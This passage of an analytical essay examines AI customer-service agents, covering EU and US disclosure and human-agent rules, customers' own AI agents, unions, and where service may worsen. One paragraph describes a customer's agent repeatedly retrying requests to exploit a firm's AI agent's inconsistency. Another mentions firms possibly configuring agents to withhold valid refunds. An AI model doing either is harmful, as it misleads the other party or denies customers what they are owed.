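The label costs almost nothing to add, but firms might lose money if customers react badly to it. In the 2019 experiment with sales calls, announcing that the caller was an AI cut sales by 80%. The effect on customer service is probably much smaller, because a person who contacts a firm about a missing parcel has more reason to stay in the conversation than a person who gets a sales call. Article 50 gives customers no right to a human agent, so if their only supplier offers nothing but software, the label informs them without improving the service they get.

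### The United States: bills and proposals

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further than the European rules. A business using AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each conversation and, on request, immediately transfer the customer to a human agent in the United States. Every business would have to certify each year to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, whether it had complied.

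The cost would be highest for firms that use offshore outsourcers. The firm in the earlier example paid $277,500 a year, with an AI agent handling the easy half of contacts and an outsourcer handling the rest at $3 each. Its bill would rise to $505,500 if every customer who needed a person asked for an American one and American staff cost an average of $6 per contact.

These duties apply to firms of any size, since the bill's 50-employee minimum covers only its separate rules on moving call centres abroad. A shop with two employees and a chatbot would have to provide an American human agent immediately, at any hour the chatbot was running. Its cheapest way to comply might be to switch the chatbot off at night, leaving customers with no service. In Mitchell (2025), *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, industry analysts warn that the bill could create more problems than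 it solves. Analysts who advise contact centres have an interest in automation, but the bill's text supports their warning in the case of small firms.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 has not become law. The latest action listed on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 29 July 2025, the day a Democrat and a Republican introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

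The FCC's proposal of March 2026 covers phone, cable, satellite television and related internet services, where switching is often hard. It would limit the share of calls that companies handle in foreign call centres, possibly to 30%, and let customers ask for a transfer to the United States. The cap is meant to bring jobs home, but unless the final rules count calls that software answers, it could speed up the automation of those jobs, because a company could meet it by moving calls from foreign agents to an AI agent.

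### When customers bring their own AI agent

Customers can also use AI agents, which could find the right form, write the complaint, wait in the queue, reject the first offer and ask for a supervisor. This would save customers time and effort on each contact, much as the firm's own AI agent lowers its cost of handling one. The European withdrawal button requires only a few pieces of information, all of which software could fill in.

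This would undermine any strategy that depends on people giving up. In the illustration of Dukes and Zhu's model, first-level agents offered a $15 voucher, and reaching a manager took an hour that customers valued at $20. Suppose 1,000 customers make one claim each. Six hundred have a valid $30 claim, 200 have a valid $80 claim, and 200 have invented an $80 claim that a manager would believe one time in four. Each review costs the firm $12 in manager time. The table shows what the firm spends before and after customers get AI agents that can escalate a claim at a cost of $1.

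| Situation | Paid to customers | Managers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers argue for themselves | $28,000 | $2,400 | $30,400 |
| AI agents escalate every claim | $40,250 | $12,000 | $52,250 |
| AI agents escalate, but first-level agents may pay $30 | $42,500 | $4,800 | $47,300 |

Of the extra $12,250 that customers receive in the second row, $9,000 goes to people with valid $30 claims and $3,250 to people who made theirs up. The third row shows how the firm might respond. Once nobody gives up, paying small claims at once is both better service and cheaper than having managers review them, so the firm raises the limit. However, a firm known to pay $30 without questions would soon attract more invented claims.

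Customers' AI agents could also exploit inconsistency in a firm's AI agent, which may refuse a request on one attempt and grant it on the next. If the firm's agent wrongly grants a request one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, a customer's agent that asks ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Firms would have good reason to limit repeated requests, but the limits would also stop honest customers from asking again after a wrong answer.

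A firm's simpler defence is to block the customer's software altogether. It can forbid the software in its terms, demand a code from the customer's phone at each step, or accept complaints only by voice. Some of these checks are justified, because a bank shouldn't move money on instructions from an unknown program. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. A firm could use the same arguments against an agent that requests refunds.

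The new consumer rights were written with people in mind, and it is unclear whether software acting for a consumer can invoke them. Spain's law gives consumers the right to a human agent, and the American bill defines a consumer as an individual. If software can invoke the right, firms may have to put employees on the phone to talk to programs. If it cannot, firms could refuse to deal with customers' AI agents, leaving customers with the same hassle as before.

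There is little direct evidence on whether customers' own AI tools help them get better treatment from firms. Interviews with Chinese merchants show that buyers already use AI-generated pictures to make dishonest refund claims. In tests such as τ-bench, language models play customers and can carry on the conversation, but the tests don't measure whether they would win better refunds from real firms. Researchers could find out by randomly giving some customers with valid claims an AI agent and comparing how much they and the others recovered.

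Such tools could also make the law more effective. Any other passengers misled by Air Canada's chatbot had little reason to pursue a claim for fifteen months to recover a few hundred dollars. Software that kept the screenshots and drafted the claim would change that. If 30% of the hypothetical airline's 1,000 misled passengers claimed, instead of one in a thousand, it would pay about $240,000, which would give it a strong reason to correct its chatbot.

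### Human agents and their unions

Unions have so far fought mainly over jobs. In 2025 the Finance Sector Union got the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to reverse 45 job cuts. It probably helped that the union's members could see call volumes rising. A year later the bank removed contractors in Johannesburg, whom no Australian union was defending.

In the United States, the Communications Workers of America backs the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The union's statement in *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Gallego's office, cites "the growing threats posed by artificial intelligence and offshoring". The bill is much tougher on offshoring. An employer that moved a call centre abroad would go on a public list for up to five years and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans, but replacing the same staff with software would carry no such penalty. The bill's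 only direct measure on AI and jobs is a government report on losses in federal call centre work. Customers would also gain a right to an American human agent, which would protect some jobs indirectly, depending on how many used it.

Doctorow's example of workers' power to protect customers is the engineer who refuses to make a product worse, or quits. A call-centre worker is far easier to replace, and can lose pay for approving too many refunds. Human agents do have discretion over small things, such as mentioning a fee the customer could reclaim. The human agent on Taobao who found the missing 55 yuan did not have to defy anyone to do so.

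An AI agent removes much of that discretion. At Meituan, the researchers capped the share of conversations that could end in a voucher when they trained the agent, and no employee decides case by case whether to exceed the cap. Only the few people who set the cap could object to it, and they never speak to the customer.

Automation also leaves fewer workers who can reveal how a firm treats its customers. Chris Colin could report on dropped calls because call-centre workers told him about them. Only a handful of people know an AI agent's instructions, and they have more to lose by talking. But those instructions are written down. If a regulator obtained a prompt or training target designed to make an AI agent withhold valid refunds, the regulator would have clearer evidence of intent than Colin could get from people who were only trying to meet a target.

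Employee representatives in Spain might learn something about how customer service software works. Spain's law requires firms to introduce customer satisfaction systems in line with labour law, and cites a clause that entitles works councils to know the rules behind algorithms affecting working conditions. Because the clause protects employees, works councils would more readily learn how software scores human agents than how it treats customers.

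### Where service is likely to get worse

Service is unlikely to decay where a contact costs the firm only the time it takes to handle, as with a question about a router or a parcel, because with AI the firm would save almost nothing by answering badly. This also holds for a monopolist, provided that the AI agent is reliable enough and customers can reach a person when it fails.

Refunds from shops are less safe, but competition gives some protection if customers buy often and can recognise a bad outcome. A shopper who never learns that they could reclaim a fee has no reason to leave, so the shop can underpay them without losing their business. Only an audit or the customer's own software is likely to catch this.

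The risk of poor service is highest when a claim is large compared with what the firm expects to earn from the customer in future, as is often the case in insurance, or when the customer has nowhere else to go, as with a regional broadband monopoly. In these cases, good service depends on a regulator that checks payouts or a claims process easy enough that few customers give up. If the only remedy is an individual lawsuit over a few hundred dollars, a firm can automate its refusals and expect most to go unchallenged.
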